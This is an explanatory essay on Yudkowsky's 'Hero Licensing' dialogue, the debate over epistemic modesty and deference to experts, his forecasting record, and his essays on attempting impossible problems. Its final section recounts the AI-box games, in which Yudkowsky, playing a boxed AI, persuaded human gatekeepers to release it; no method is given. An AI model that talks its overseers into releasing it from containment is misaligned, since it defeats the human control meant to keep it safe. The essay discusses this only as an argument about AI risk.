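# Yudkowsky on "hero licensing" and doing the impossible in AI alignment

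## What is a "hero license", and why does Yudkowsky reject the demand for one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and researcher and one of the founders of AI alignment research. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, above all ones smarter than people, pursue what their makers intend. Yudkowsky earlier called this goal "Friendly AI". To work on the problem, he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Many readers know him instead for his fiction. Between February 2010 and March 2015 he published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a fan fiction serial of 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. In it he uses J. K. Rowling's story to teach cognitive science, philosophy and the scientific method.

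A "hero license" is Yudkowsky's mocking name for the standing people expect someone to have before attempting something ambitious. He thinks the demand is a mistake because a project's chances depend on the work itself, and a person's rank is a poor guide to them. He made this case in *Hero Licensing*, a long invented conversation about HPMOR. He wrote most of it in 2014 and posted it in 2017 as a supplement to his book *Inadequate Equilibria*.

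### The book behind the dialogue

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes the book as a meditation on when, if ever, it is rational to act as if you know better than the leading experts. Yudkowsky answers by looking at what the experts gain by being right. Where many clever people earn a fortune by spotting errors, as in the pricing of large companies' shares, an outsider should assume the errors have already been corrected. Elsewhere, institutions often leave important things undone because nobody there is rewarded for doing them. He calls this claim "civilizational inadequacy".

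A system can be inadequate without being exploitable by an outsider, and much of the book depends on this distinction. The main example in Yudkowsky's *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the opening chapter, is the Bank of Japan, which in his view created too little money for years and cost the country trillions of dollars in growth. Nobody could get rich by knowing this, because traders had already priced the bad policy into Japanese shares. Only the bank's governors could change the policy, and they earned no bonus if the economy did better. Matthew Barnett's *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) argues that Yudkowsky got the Japanese case wrong, and that the error undermines a key point of the book. Yudkowsky's other example is his wife's severe winter depression, which the standard lightbox did not help. He found no published trial of much brighter light, spent about $600 on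 LED bulbs, strung up 130 of them, and reported that her symptoms mostly went away. If he is right, medicine had left a gap that one household could use, though he did not expect money or fame from it.

Yudkowsky is arguing against epistemic modesty, or "modest epistemology" as he calls it, which means letting the views of peers and experts largely settle what you believe, whatever your own reasoning says. Modest people often make forecasts using the outside view, which is what matters for the hero license. Taking the outside view of a project means estimating its chances from the record of similar projects, its "reference class", and not from its details. The inside view uses the details. For example, someone who has watched a hundred restaurants open and sixty close can use that record to estimate the next one's chances without knowing anything else about it.

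### Ten percent or a tenth of a percent

Yudkowsky sets the conversation in a park in Redwood City, California, in 2010. His younger self (Eliezer, from here on) is writing HPMOR in his off hours when Pat Modesto, who knows the Harry Potter fan fiction community well, sees the screen. A Masked Stranger, clearly Yudkowsky from 2014, joins them and says the book will become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on FanFiction.Net. It will get at least 15 million page views and fan translations into many languages, and it will help bring an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist to MIRI's workshops. The Stranger asks how likely an outcome at least that good is. Eliezer says about 10%, while Pat thinks 0.1% would be extremely generous.

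Eliezer estimates the book's chance of success by imagining bets. He would gladly stake $1 to win $20 on it, which is a good bet if the chance is better than 1 in 21, or about 5%. He would start to feel nervous if the prize were only $4, since that bet needs a chance better than 1 in 5. He settles near the geometric mean of the two payoffs, √(20 × 4) ≈ 8.9, or roughly 9 to 1 against, which is a 10% chance. When Pat presses him, he admits that he chose the 20 and the 4 by intuition alone.

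Whether an intuition of this kind is worth anything depends on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and results. When a well-calibrated person gives things a 90% chance, nine in ten of them happen. Eliezer says he has practised this and checked his results. On a test from the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, he gave ten ranges that he was 90% sure contained the right answer, and exactly one missed. The Stranger adds a study by the psychologists Stanovich and West in which 88% of participants were systematically overconfident, so 12% were not. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody can escape overconfidence, but it is weak evidence about Eliezer. Somebody whose ranges contained the right answer only 80% of the time would still score exactly nine out of ten on 27% of such tests, compared with 39% for somebody with perfect calibration. A test on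 general facts may also be a poor measure of how well a person judges his own unfinished novel.

Pat gets to 0.1% by counting rivals. Of the 500,000 stories, 90% are bad, and 90% of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. Pat grants that Eliezer could reach the top tenth of those, where he would be one of 500. Better stories on other sites bring the chance down to about 1 in 1,000. The Stranger replies that he is trying not to cry at the thought of a world with a thousand other stories as good as HPMOR. The joke makes a real objection, because the last steps of Pat's calculation work only if each author in the top group is equally likely to come first. If a few are far ahead of the others, and an author has good reason to think he is one of them, the number of rivals is a poor guide to his chances. Eliezer says he has read the best-regarded stories and can see for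 himself how strong the competition is.

The two figures also measure slightly different things. Eliezer's 10% is the chance of any outcome he would value at least as much as the one described, while Pat's 0.1% is the chance of writing the best story of all. Neither character notices this difference, which may account for some of the hundredfold gap.

Before counting any rivals, Pat questions Eliezer about his own record. Eliezer has never written Harry Potter fan fiction, has consulted none of the leading authors, and cannot name a single award in the field. The Stranger adds that Eliezer watched the films of books four to six but never read the books. When Pat asks what he has done that could justify 10%, Eliezer accuses Pat of "demanding to see my hero license". Pat calls this an ad hominem and says the question still stands. Pat is right on the narrow point, because past work is ordinary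 evidence about future work, and a person can ask for it without caring about rank.

### The trouble with multiplying

After counting the rivals, Pat asks which factors matter most for success. Eliezer names five, and Pat puts generous-sounding numbers on the first four:

- 80% that Eliezer keeps up his enthusiasm
- 50% that he writes fast enough
- 25% that he can get the story in his head onto the page
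- 50% that he learns quickly enough to make up for his known weaknesses

Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.05. That is half of Eliezer's 10%, and Pat has not yet counted the fifth factor, how readers will react.

Yudkowsky's replies to this are the most useful part of the dialogue for forecasters. The first is that the factors depend on one another. An author who keeps his enthusiasm is more likely to write fast and to go on learning. The correct rule multiplies conditional probabilities: the chance of enthusiasm, times the chance of speed given enthusiasm, and so on. This can change the result a lot. Raising the second, third and fourth factors to 60%, 35% and 60% brings the product to 10%. Pat offers to ask the questions again in conditional form, but Eliezer doubts that the answers would change, since people tend to pick a number that sounds reasonable however the question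 is worded.

A second fault in Pat's calculation is that it treats every factor as necessary for success. HPMOR might win an audience, stall when its author slows down, and still have a large effect. By multiplying the probabilities of all the factors, Pat counts only one route to success and gives the others a probability of zero. Eliezer complains that in Pat's universe nobody ever tries harder or repairs something after it goes wrong.

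A longer list also tends to lower the final estimate, because no probability is above 1 and each new factor can only reduce the product or leave it unchanged. Ten factors at 50% each multiply to about 0.1%, which happens to be Pat's original figure. For the product to reach 10%, the ten factors would have to average about 79%, and few people give numbers that high to things they have just been asked to worry about. Eliezer also cites research by van Boven and Epley on how splitting a category into parts raises the total probability people assign to it. For example, experienced car mechanics asked separately about dead batteries, alternator problems and spark plugs give them a much higher total probability than they give to "electrical system failures". The Stranger calls the whole pattern the multiple-stage fallacy.

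The Stranger concludes that multiplying guessed probabilities for each step is not worth repairing as a method, and that people should stop estimating success this way, which seems too strong. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics, and some outcomes do need every step. One reader of the dialogue offered the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, as a breakdown that holds up fairly well. Someone with a bad plan might also use the objection to avoid looking at its weak points. Yudkowsky partly allows for this, since the Stranger still approves of listing the ways a project could fail and deciding in advance what to do about each. He objects to putting a guessed number on every item and trusting the product.

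When Pat wonders whether Eliezer will say that the project is so important that even a 0.0001% chance of success would justify it, Eliezer answers, "I never say that. Ever." Yudkowsky's refusal is sensible, because a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be made to justify almost anything. But it means that the case for attempting HPMOR, or alignment, depends on the chance of success being reasonably large, so he cannot avoid the question of who has estimated that chance correctly.

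### Why Yudkowsky thinks the real issue is status

Halfway through the dialogue, Pat surprises Eliezer by saying it is quite believable that Eliezer could make an important contribution to Friendly AI, because hardly anybody else is working on it, while thousands of authors compete to write the best fan fiction. A passer-by called Maude Stevens objects that it is absurd to think fan fiction could be harder than saving the world. Eliezer agrees with her that alignment is harder, but for a different reason, which is that a theory of alignment has to satisfy many strict requirements at once, whereas many different books could succeed.

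The Stranger explains that Pat knows the ranks and prizes of the fan fiction world, so an outsider who hopes to reach the top of it strikes him as insolent. AI alignment carries no such prestige for him. Maude has never heard of the fan fiction hierarchy, but she feels the importance of alignment, on which the future may depend, so she wants a far more impressive license for working on it. Yudkowsky's theory is that most people instinctively feel that a person must already hold a certain rank before reaching for a higher one. Merely thinking you have a fair chance of doing something important counts as a claim to rank, and other people feel an urge to slap it down. Eliezer had supposed that people object only when somebody claims honours for work not yet done, and he points out that Einstein was a patent examiner before 1905. The Stranger answers that the instinct is not a prediction about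 who will succeed, so examples like Einstein do not weaken it.

This theory connects to the book because if a person of low rank must not be able to do better than the experts, then the experts must be doing well. Pat and Maude each imagine a world in which they are. Pat's contains a thousand stories as good as HPMOR. Maude begins by saying that machine ethicists and economists already have the alignment problem covered. When Eliezer replies that they work on different questions, she supposes that grantmakers have studied the matter and found it a pseudo-problem. He answers that researchers have reached no such consensus. She then suggests that the grantmakers may have decided to wait until AI is more advanced, and he asks where the papers and analyses behind that decision are. Her reasons change, but she continues to assume that nobody important has overlooked anything. Yudkowsky calls the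 world she describes the Adequate World, where serious technical work on alignment would have been under way since the 1960s.

Yudkowsky gives a more careful version in a chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria* on status regulation and anxious underconfidence. Anxious underconfidence is a fear of failing that is out of proportion to the consequences of failure. His example is a person who liked physics but was training as a nurse, because success at nursing was certain. Status regulation is the slapdown instinct, which Yudkowsky says he does not feel himself. His evidence for this instinct is that people who appeal to the outside view accuse the ambitious of overconfidence far more often than they accuse anyone of aiming too low, even though too much confidence and too little are equal errors. In a 2017 review of the book, the blogger Bayesian Investor recognised anxious underconfidence from experience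 and found status regulation plausible but harder to detect.

That verdict on the evidence seems about right, because Pat and Maude are characters and Yudkowsky gave them the motives he then uncovers. Readers of the dialogue raised similar doubts. One asked what experiment could show that the instinct exists. Another noted that a wish for status would explain the opposite behaviour just as well, since picking a fight with an expert puts you on the expert's level. That reader suggested that people avoid ambitious projects simply because they feel losses more strongly than gains.

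### Does the argument hold?

Even if the theory is true and Pat is guarding a hierarchy, 0.1% could still be the right number, because people with bad motives can calculate correctly. Yudkowsky opens the chapter on status by saying one should show that an idea is wrong before explaining why people believe it, and he warns there against rejecting a conclusion just because someone argued for it badly. The case against Pat's estimate therefore rests on the objections about rivals and multiplication. They show that his methods are unreliable and can produce almost any low figure, so 10% remains possible, but they don't show that it is correct.

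Status can also be a legitimate part of a forecast. Another reader of the dialogue observed that "most reviewed story on a fan fiction site" is a measure of standing in a community, so the community's customs, including whom its members admire, help predict which story will earn that title. This makes Pat's questions about awards and recommendation sites look less like snobbery.

Most readers, though, will find HPMOR's success persuasive. If somebody had written down both forecasts in 2010, that success would have favoured Eliezer's by 100 to 1, because he gave it a probability of 0.10 and Pat gave it 0.001. Failure would have favoured Pat's by only 0.999 to 0.90, or about 1.1 to 1. It would take around 44 failures at these odds to cancel one success.

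Yudkowsky says that the conversation with Pat never took place, and that none of Pat's questions crossed his mind when he was planning HPMOR. Nobody wrote the forecasts down at the time, so the 10% is his reconstruction, made after he knew the result, of what he would have said. He also chose the example because it had worked. The dialogue mentions another ambitious project from 2010, a nonfiction book on rationality that was going slowly and that he hoped would reach a wide audience, but he gives no odds for it. Without knowing how many such projects there were, a reader cannot tell whether HPMOR was one success in two attempts or one in fifty.

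Pat is also an easy forecaster to beat. Bayesian Investor points out that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies unusually accurate forecasters, advises people to balance the outside view with the inside view, whereas Yudkowsky treats them as rivals. A forecaster who did this might have started from Pat's count, raised the estimate a lot because of the quality of Yudkowsky's earlier writing, and stopped at 3%. Success would favour an estimate of 10% over one of 3% by only about 3 to 1.

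Yudkowsky anticipates some of this. Pat concedes in the dialogue that if HPMOR does succeed, he ought to question his method rather than dismiss the success as a thousand-to-one fluke. Dismissing a lottery win that way would be right, because everybody knows how to calculate a lottery's odds. But the Stranger adds that somebody who hears the story only afterwards has to allow for hindsight, and may never be able to trust the evidence as much as a witness like Pat, who heard the prediction first. This explains well why Yudkowsky himself might reasonably draw more confidence from HPMOR than his readers can, but it also means that readers are entitled to reserve judgment.

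His other reply is that he has private evidence, because he knows the book he is trying to write and Pat does not. Pat objects that cranks in physics also claim to have evidence they can't pass on. Eliezer answers that a critic like Pat would be unpersuaded whether or not the project was going to work, so the failure to persuade him is not evidence either way. That is correct, but by the same reasoning Eliezer's feeling of knowing is not evidence either, since cranks have it too. One reader thought Pat had missed a better clue, which was that the writing was already under way and going well. Eliezer could share that evidence by posting a chapter.

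The case against the license is strongest here, because Eliezer was using spare hours and says he will give up if HPMOR does not work the first time. With so little at stake, it hardly matters whether his chance of success is 10% or 1%, and the quickest way to find out whether it will work is to try. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's conclusion, Yudkowsky urges readers to test their skills whenever they can get an answer within minutes or a week. He also expects somebody to misuse his advice horribly, and thinks it will help the underconfident more than the overconfident.

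Asking for credentials is more reasonable when the person asking is paying for the work. One reader of the dialogue remarked that a philanthropist who asks why you think you are good enough may only want to know where the money is going, and that the question needs an answer. MIRI's work is closer to that case than HPMOR was. The Eliezer of the dialogue plans to put far more effort into alignment than into fiction. He could also post a first chapter of HPMOR and learn from the reviews whether it worked, but an alignment researcher has no comparable way to learn whether an idea will hold for a machine smarter than its makers.

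## When should you trust your own judgment over that of the experts?

When no quick test is available, a person who disagrees with the experts has to decide how much their own reasoning should count. Gregory Lewis, who works on the risk of biological catastrophes, thinks it should count for almost nothing. He published *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) while the first chapters of Yudkowsky's book were appearing online. He uses "credence" to mean the probability a person gives to a claim, and "epistemic peer" to mean someone as likely as you to get the question right. Lewis argues that in virtually all cases the credences of your peers and superiors should dominate yours, and that your own conviction should count for no more than any single peer's.

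### Lewis's case for deference

Lewis begins with two people, Adam and Beatrice, looking at a tree. They are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons, but Adam still puts the chance that it is an oak at 80% and Beatrice puts it at 40%. Oliver knows nothing about trees, only that the two are equally reliable. He should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% as well, since they also know that they are equally reliable. Adam is just as likely as Beatrice to be missing something about the leaves, even though he may feel that the mistake is hers.

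According to Lewis, Adam should do better by setting aside what he knows about leaves, odd as that seems, because his 80% already sums up that knowledge. If he moves to 60% and then raises it slightly because the leaves still look convincing, he counts that evidence twice.

Averaging more people's guesses reduces the error, just as averaging repeated readings from a bad thermometer does. If each guess has a typical error of σ and the errors are independent, the average of n guesses has a typical error of σ/√n. Ten people cut the error to about a third, and a hundred cut it to a tenth. Averaging helps much less when errors are correlated. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they read the same books, the average of a hundred guesses still has about 55% of one person's error, and another million guesses would barely improve it.

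Experts have usually spent years on evidence that an amateur has never seen, so an expert's credence reflects much more information than an amateur's. Lewis compares the expert to an atomic clock and the amateur to a sundial, which adds nothing about the time once someone has read the clock.

Splitting the difference is only a rule of thumb, as Lewis admits in a note. He borrows an example from the software developer Hal Finney. Somebody flips two coins and shows one to you and the other to a friend. You each see heads, so you each give a 50% chance that both coins are heads, and averaging leaves you at 50%. But once you hear each other's numbers, you should both say 100%, because anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%. People with different evidence should sometimes end up more confident than any of them was at the start.

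Lewis advises finding the people most likely to know and believing them if they agree. If they disagree, you should have little confidence in any answer. An amateur who thinks he has caught the experts in a mistake has to answer "How are you better?" Lewis imagines a student who learns in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage must destroy jobs. In a poll, 38 American economists were about evenly divided on whether it would, and all of them presumably know what the introductory class teaches. Showing that economists have political biases would not help the student unless he is so much less biased that it makes up for knowing less.

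### Three objections to modesty

Most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently give it up. Lewis replies that many of these critics defend a person's right to stand firm, not the claim that standing firm makes anyone more accurate. He adds that most theories of belief have problems when applied to themselves. He asks people to be modest about everything except modesty itself, which he admits is inelegant. The exception is also large, because it lets him trust his own reasoning on the question that determines how to treat all the others.

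*Epistemic modesty*, a post on the blog Thinking Complete whose author had reached the symmetry argument independently, describes a related difficulty. Someone who admits that his reasoning may be flawed should become a little less confident. But his new, humbler reasoning may be flawed too, so he should lower his confidence again. Unless something limits these steps, he ends up believing very little.

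Another objection is that experts have often laughed at people who turned out to be right. Lewis answers that modesty only has to do better on average, and that mavericks are usually wrong. He compares the best contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bold guesses succeed more often than chance but still fail most of the time. He concludes that when a good contrarian attacks a consensus, you should become less confident in it, but not adopt the contrarian's view. This sounds plausible, but Lewis offers it as an impression and has not counted how often contrarians were right or wrong.

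Lewis has more trouble with questions where it is unclear who the experts are. He imagines that if someone had asked in the early 1940s whether bombs could become vastly more powerful, explosives specialists would have said no and the Manhattan Project's physicists would have said yes. He suggests looking for signs such as whether one group persuaded the other once they talked, but he admits that this starts to resemble studying the question yourself.

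### Yudkowsky's case against it

Yudkowsky raises the same problem in the later chapters of *Inadequate Equilibria*. He once asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God when most people do, and the man answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky replies that anyone who says this is already using his own judgment about when to defer. If he can choose to defer only to eminent scientists, a believer can choose to defer only to priests.

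The researcher Carl Shulman put similar cases to Lewis, who gave God's existence a probability of 10%, the resurrection of Jesus 0.5%, cold fusion one in 100,000 and extrasensory perception one in a million. To reach 10% for God, Lewis discounts the world's believers because they did not form their beliefs independently, and philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. These adjustments are reasonable, but they depend on Lewis's own judgment, and someone else could use the same method and get 2% or 40%.

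Yudkowsky also thinks that modest people ignore evidence about themselves. He says they take a very general description, such as "someone who thinks his reasoning is better than average", and assume they are only as reliable as the average person who fits it. He compares this to dreaming. Dreamers usually believe they are awake, so if you knew only that you believed you were awake, you would have to allow roughly a one in three chance that you were asleep. But a waking person has much more evidence than that, and can use it even though dreamers fail to.

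The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objects to this in *Book Review* (2017), recalling three patients on one ward in Ypsilanti who each believed he was Jesus and could see that the other two were deluded. Alexander imagines one of them citing the word of an archangel and another a vision of a dove. These details seem to set each man apart, but he would do better to ignore them. Yudkowsky therefore needs special evidence about himself that is actually correlated with being right. He cites his knowledge of probability theory and his practice at abandoning bad beliefs quickly. The economist Robin Hanson, who used to share a blog with him, objects in *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017) that Yudkowsky gives no data showing that people with these skills are right more often, or by how much.

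Yudkowsky accepts the outside view when past cases closely resemble the new one. He cites a 2002 study of Christmas shopping in which people who described their plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who only gave a date expected to finish four days before, and both groups finished about three days before. He thinks the method fails for new kinds of project, because each side can choose whichever past cases suit it. One founder told him that the founder's startup would probably grow no larger than the average firm in a related industry. Yudkowsky thought the founder should have asked how many people needed the product, since customers would use it quite differently from that industry's products.

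He also defers to particular people who have earned it. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs for volunteers to teach, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise one and see what happened. The lesson failed, and he became reluctant to disagree with her. He points out that trusting whoever had the better reputation would have favoured his judgment over hers, because he looked like the more accomplished teacher at the time.

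Yudkowsky says he would take modesty more seriously if he saw modest people achieving more than others. Alexander thinks this is the wrong test, because modesty mostly prevents losses. His father used to come home from sales presentations convinced he should buy a time-share, and his family would remind him that everybody who bought one regretted it. He never bought one. Nobody becomes famous for avoiding a bad purchase, so looking for great achievements will miss most of the benefit of modesty.

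### What the Bank of Japan example shows

Yudkowsky's best answer to "How are you better?" is that you sometimes don't have to be better than the experts, because they have little reason to act on what they know. Alexander illustrates this with invented scores for a central banker's reputation. Keeping money tight looks responsible, so the banker scores 10 if the economy then booms and 0 if it collapses. Creating a lot of money looks reckless, so he scores 10 for a boom and −10 for a collapse. Suppose tight money gives a 40% chance of a boom, for an expected score of 4. Loose money needs a 70% chance of a boom to match that, since 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. A banker could therefore be sure that loose money would raise the chance of a boom to 60% and still refuse it.

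Lewis accepts that incentives distort expert opinion, but doubts that they often make it worse than an amateur's. A drug company wants favourable results whether or not its drug works, but those results are easier to get if it does.

Hanson thinks incentives explain only part of what Yudkowsky promises his readers. They explain how people can sometimes improve on official advice for themselves. A driver with GPS, for example, can find a better route than the road signs give, because officials place some signs to keep traffic away from residents. But Yudkowsky also says readers can often pick the right side when experts disagree. Hanson objects that this takes better judgment than those experts have, and that knowing institutions are broken doesn't give readers that judgment.

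When Yudkowsky criticized the Bank of Japan for creating too little money, he was siding with some eminent economists against others, which is much less daring than defying a whole profession. As he explains in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he read economists' blogs, especially Scott Sumner's, and decided whom to trust, rather than working out the criticism himself. He later found that Nobel laureates had made the same criticism.

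Yudkowsky believed that events had proved him right. Less than a month after a friend questioned his claim, the Bank of Japan set out to double the money supply under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) then grew by 2.3% after a falling trend. Barnett checked the official figures and found no falling trend before 2013, apart from the drop in the global recession. He found that growth in 2013 was about 2.0% and saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. The bank also did not achieve lasting inflation near its 2% target until at least 2022.

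Barnett still thinks the bank was probably right to create more money. Responding to his critique, Sumner said there was substantial evidence that the policy had helped, including lower unemployment and higher share prices, but that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. Sumner thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Most likely, Yudkowsky chose the better side but greatly overstated both the size of the bank's mistake and how clearly events had confirmed it. The argument about incentives can still hold, since it never depended on Japan alone. But Yudkowsky misread the results of the case he had offered as evidence that a careful amateur can be confident about such things.

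### How deference can mislead a group

Sumner is more modest about his opinions than Yudkowsky was on his behalf. In a passage Lewis quotes, Sumner says economists like him should look for the truth independently of the consensus but, if made dictator, should carry out the consensus policy rather than their own. Lewis makes the same distinction between a credence "by my lights", which is your own impression, and one "all things considered", which takes account of what everyone else thinks.

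If two people estimate the same quantity with independent errors, each with a variance of 1, the second person can gain by deferring to the first. (Variance is the average squared error, for guesses that are right on average.) When she hears the first person's guess and moves halfway towards it, her error becomes the average of the two original errors, and its variance falls to 0.5.

Now somebody else averages the two reports. If she had reported her original guess, the variance of the average would have been 0.5. But her report already contains half of the first person's guess, so the average gives three quarters of the weight to his error and one quarter to hers. Its variance is (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625. Using his guess improved her own estimate but raised the variance of the average by 25%.

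Lewis gives a similar example with Adam and Beatrice. Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% out of respect for Adam, who stays at 80%. Charlie, whose own impression is also 40%, then averages the three numbers and gets 60%. The average of their original impressions is about 53%. Adam's opinion counted for half of the total when it should have counted for a third. In a large community, this can produce a confident consensus that rests on very few people's thinking.

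The remedy is for people to report their own impressions but act on their all-things-considered views. In the calculation, the second person would tell others her original guess and use the improved one for her own decisions. Lewis gives the same answer to the objection that progress needs dissenters. A scientist can develop a theory and argue for it in public while believing it is probably wrong, because the field gains when many people explore unlikely ideas and a few of them succeed.

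It is a good answer, though hard to live by. Lewis himself wonders whether most people could spend a career on an idea they expect to fail, and whether the best scientists need to be overconfident. Hanson allows people attempting a big advance to assume they are better than others, but only on topics close to their work.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in a reply to Hanson called "You Have the Right to Think". The rights he lists include disagreeing with somebody even when you believe they reason better than you. Sarah Constantin, in *the right to be wrong* (2017), points out that if somebody knows better than you in every relevant way, you are by definition more likely to be right if you listen. She still defends the right, on the grounds that a free society should not punish people for mistakes and that anyone doing original work has to make a lot of them. Those are good reasons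 to try an unlikely idea, but they don't make it more likely to be true.

### Is Yudkowsky overconfident?

Readers of Yudkowsky have to make the same choice about him. By 2022 he was saying that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and many people found this frightening partly because of who was saying it. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argues that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long time. His clearest evidence is a set of earlier predictions:

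- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would wipe out humanity by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".
- In a 2008 debate with Hanson he imagined a few programmers with little computing power making a sudden breakthrough, "a brain in a box in a basement". Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

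Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50% when, in Garfinkel's view, the arguments still had large gaps. This is harder to count as a mistake, because nobody yet knows the outcome. Garfinkel says he chose examples that reflect badly on Yudkowsky, and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. After a long discussion, he conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer. He also said he might drop one example, about whether theorems on rational choice tell us much about future AI.

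One researcher replied that people who work on new questions will have mixed records, and that cautious people have cleaner ones partly because they make fewer large claims. On this view, Yudkowsky deserves unusual weight because he saw early that AI risk was worth studying, even if his probabilities are too extreme. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an original thinker, but answered that people now need to know whether the risk is nearer 5% or 99%, and that originality is a poor guide to that. The two positions are fairly compatible, since Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to read his arguments even though it gives little reason to adopt his probabilities.

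The researcher also noted that comparing track records is unfair if some people publish their own impressions and others publish views adjusted towards the consensus. The first group will look wilder even if its members think just as well. This may excuse some of Yudkowsky's boldness, but he rejects most of that adjustment, so his published numbers are probably close to the ones he acts on.

His mistakes about AI do not all run in the same direction. The friend who questioned him about Japan also won money from him by betting that AI would improve on certain measures faster than Yudkowsky expected. He did better in a public disagreement with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress. Around the start of 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that by 2025 an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school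 students. Christiano gave about 8%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that their systems had solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score.

The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by about 2 to 1, because he gave it roughly twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who thought beforehand that Christiano was three times as likely to be the better forecaster should still favour Christiano by 3 to 2. It would take four independent results this strong to favour Yudkowsky by more than 10 to 1.

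A confident prediction that fails can count for much more. Yudkowsky gave no probability for nanotechnology by 2010, but suppose he meant 90% and a more cautious person would have said 10%. The failure would then favour the cautious person by 9 to 1, slightly more than three Olympiad results could cancel. How much a prediction he made at 20 should count against him decades later is a separate question. A reader of his chapter against modesty suggested that he enter a forecasting tournament, where he would have to state his odds in advance on many questions chosen by someone else.

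## How should you work on a problem that looks impossible?

Yudkowsky had to decide how to work on a problem he saw no way to solve. He gave one answer in two essays in 2008 and another in 2022, when he had come to expect failure. Many readers took the later answer for surrender.

### Two meanings of "impossible"

*On Doing the Impossible* (2008) distinguishes two meanings of "impossible". Sometimes it means that somebody has proved, from stated axioms, that a thing cannot happen. For example, physicists understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them will run forever. More often it only means "I can't see any way to do that", which may reflect the speaker's knowledge more than the problem itself.

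Yudkowsky thinks a confusing problem often looks easier after a year or two of work, if the person has enough ability and avoids unproductive approaches. People who call it impossible never do that work, so it still looks impossible to them. He gives an example from 1998, when the entrepreneur Brian Atkins asked him whether a team of reasonable size could carry out his plan for a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky said it would take thirty years and a Manhattan Project. A year or two later he thought a small organisation could make a start, and that was how MIRI began.

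He admits the plan they started with was entirely wrong. So the example shows only that the problem came to look easier, which can happen when someone understands a problem or just gets used to it. The claim is also hard to test, because one can use the provisos about ability and blind alleys to explain away any failure.

Yudkowsky doesn't recommend any of this to everybody. He writes that most people should always stick to the possible, and that everyone should do so most of the time. He compares attempting the impossible to a poker game in which exceptional talent only gets you a seat at the table, and the chips you can lose are years of your life.

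### Setting out to win

Yudkowsky's *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) ranks four levels of effort, two of them under Japanese names:

- *Tsuyoku naritai* ("I want to become stronger"): you keep improving on your earlier failures.
- *Isshokenmei*: you make a desperate effort, as if your life depended on it.
- Extraordinary effort: you leave the methods you learned and try things that other people aren't doing.
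- Doing the impossible: you set out to solve the problem, and nothing less counts.

You can succeed at any of the first three and still leave the problem unsolved. Somebody who brainstorms for five minutes, comes up with some wild ideas and sees that none of them will work has made the effort he promised. He can stop there if he only meant to try, but not if he meant to win. Yudkowsky drew this distinction in an earlier essay, "Trying to Try". He suspects that AI researchers who call Friendly AI impossible would, if pressed, spend five minutes on it just so they could say they had.

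Intending to win is different from expecting to win. Yudkowsky tells people not to raise their estimate of success at all, because faith in victory is another way to escape the strain of not knowing. They should keep every reason for failure in mind, or they will settle for an answer that doesn't work. He adds that someone who can state exactly why a problem is impossible is often close to solving it. For the same reason, he distrusts easy proposals for Friendly AI, such as building a trustworthy community out of untrustworthy AIs.

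When people asked Yudkowsky how likely anyone was to build a Friendly AI, he said he didn't know how to answer. He thought the chance was not zero, but that it depended so heavily on his own choices and on unknowns that any number he gave would be very unstable. One reader replied that the outside view is most useful in exactly these cases.

Yudkowsky's refusal to estimate the chance of success does little harm to someone already working on the problem, because an estimate wouldn't change what they do in the next hour. An estimate would be more useful to someone choosing between this problem and another. The refusal also fits badly with "Hero Licensing", where he declines to justify a project by a tiny chance of success, because without an estimate he can't tell whether his chance is tiny.

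### The AI-box games

As an example, Yudkowsky described some games he had played. People kept telling him that programmers could make a dangerous AI harmless by keeping it on an isolated computer. He thought a superintelligent AI would persuade somebody to let it out. When one person doubted that any words could do this, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself and to pay $10 if the other player, the "gatekeeper", did not let him out. Gatekeepers could resist however they liked, even by refusing to be convinced, as long as they kept talking until the agreed time. Neither player could reveal what they had said.

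Yudkowsky won, and then won again for $20 against a better-known sceptic. Others offered stakes in the thousands of dollars. After checking that they could afford to lose, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose. He has said only that he won without a clever trick and "just did it the hard way". One gatekeeper who lost said that both players had kept to the spirit of the rules as well as the letter.

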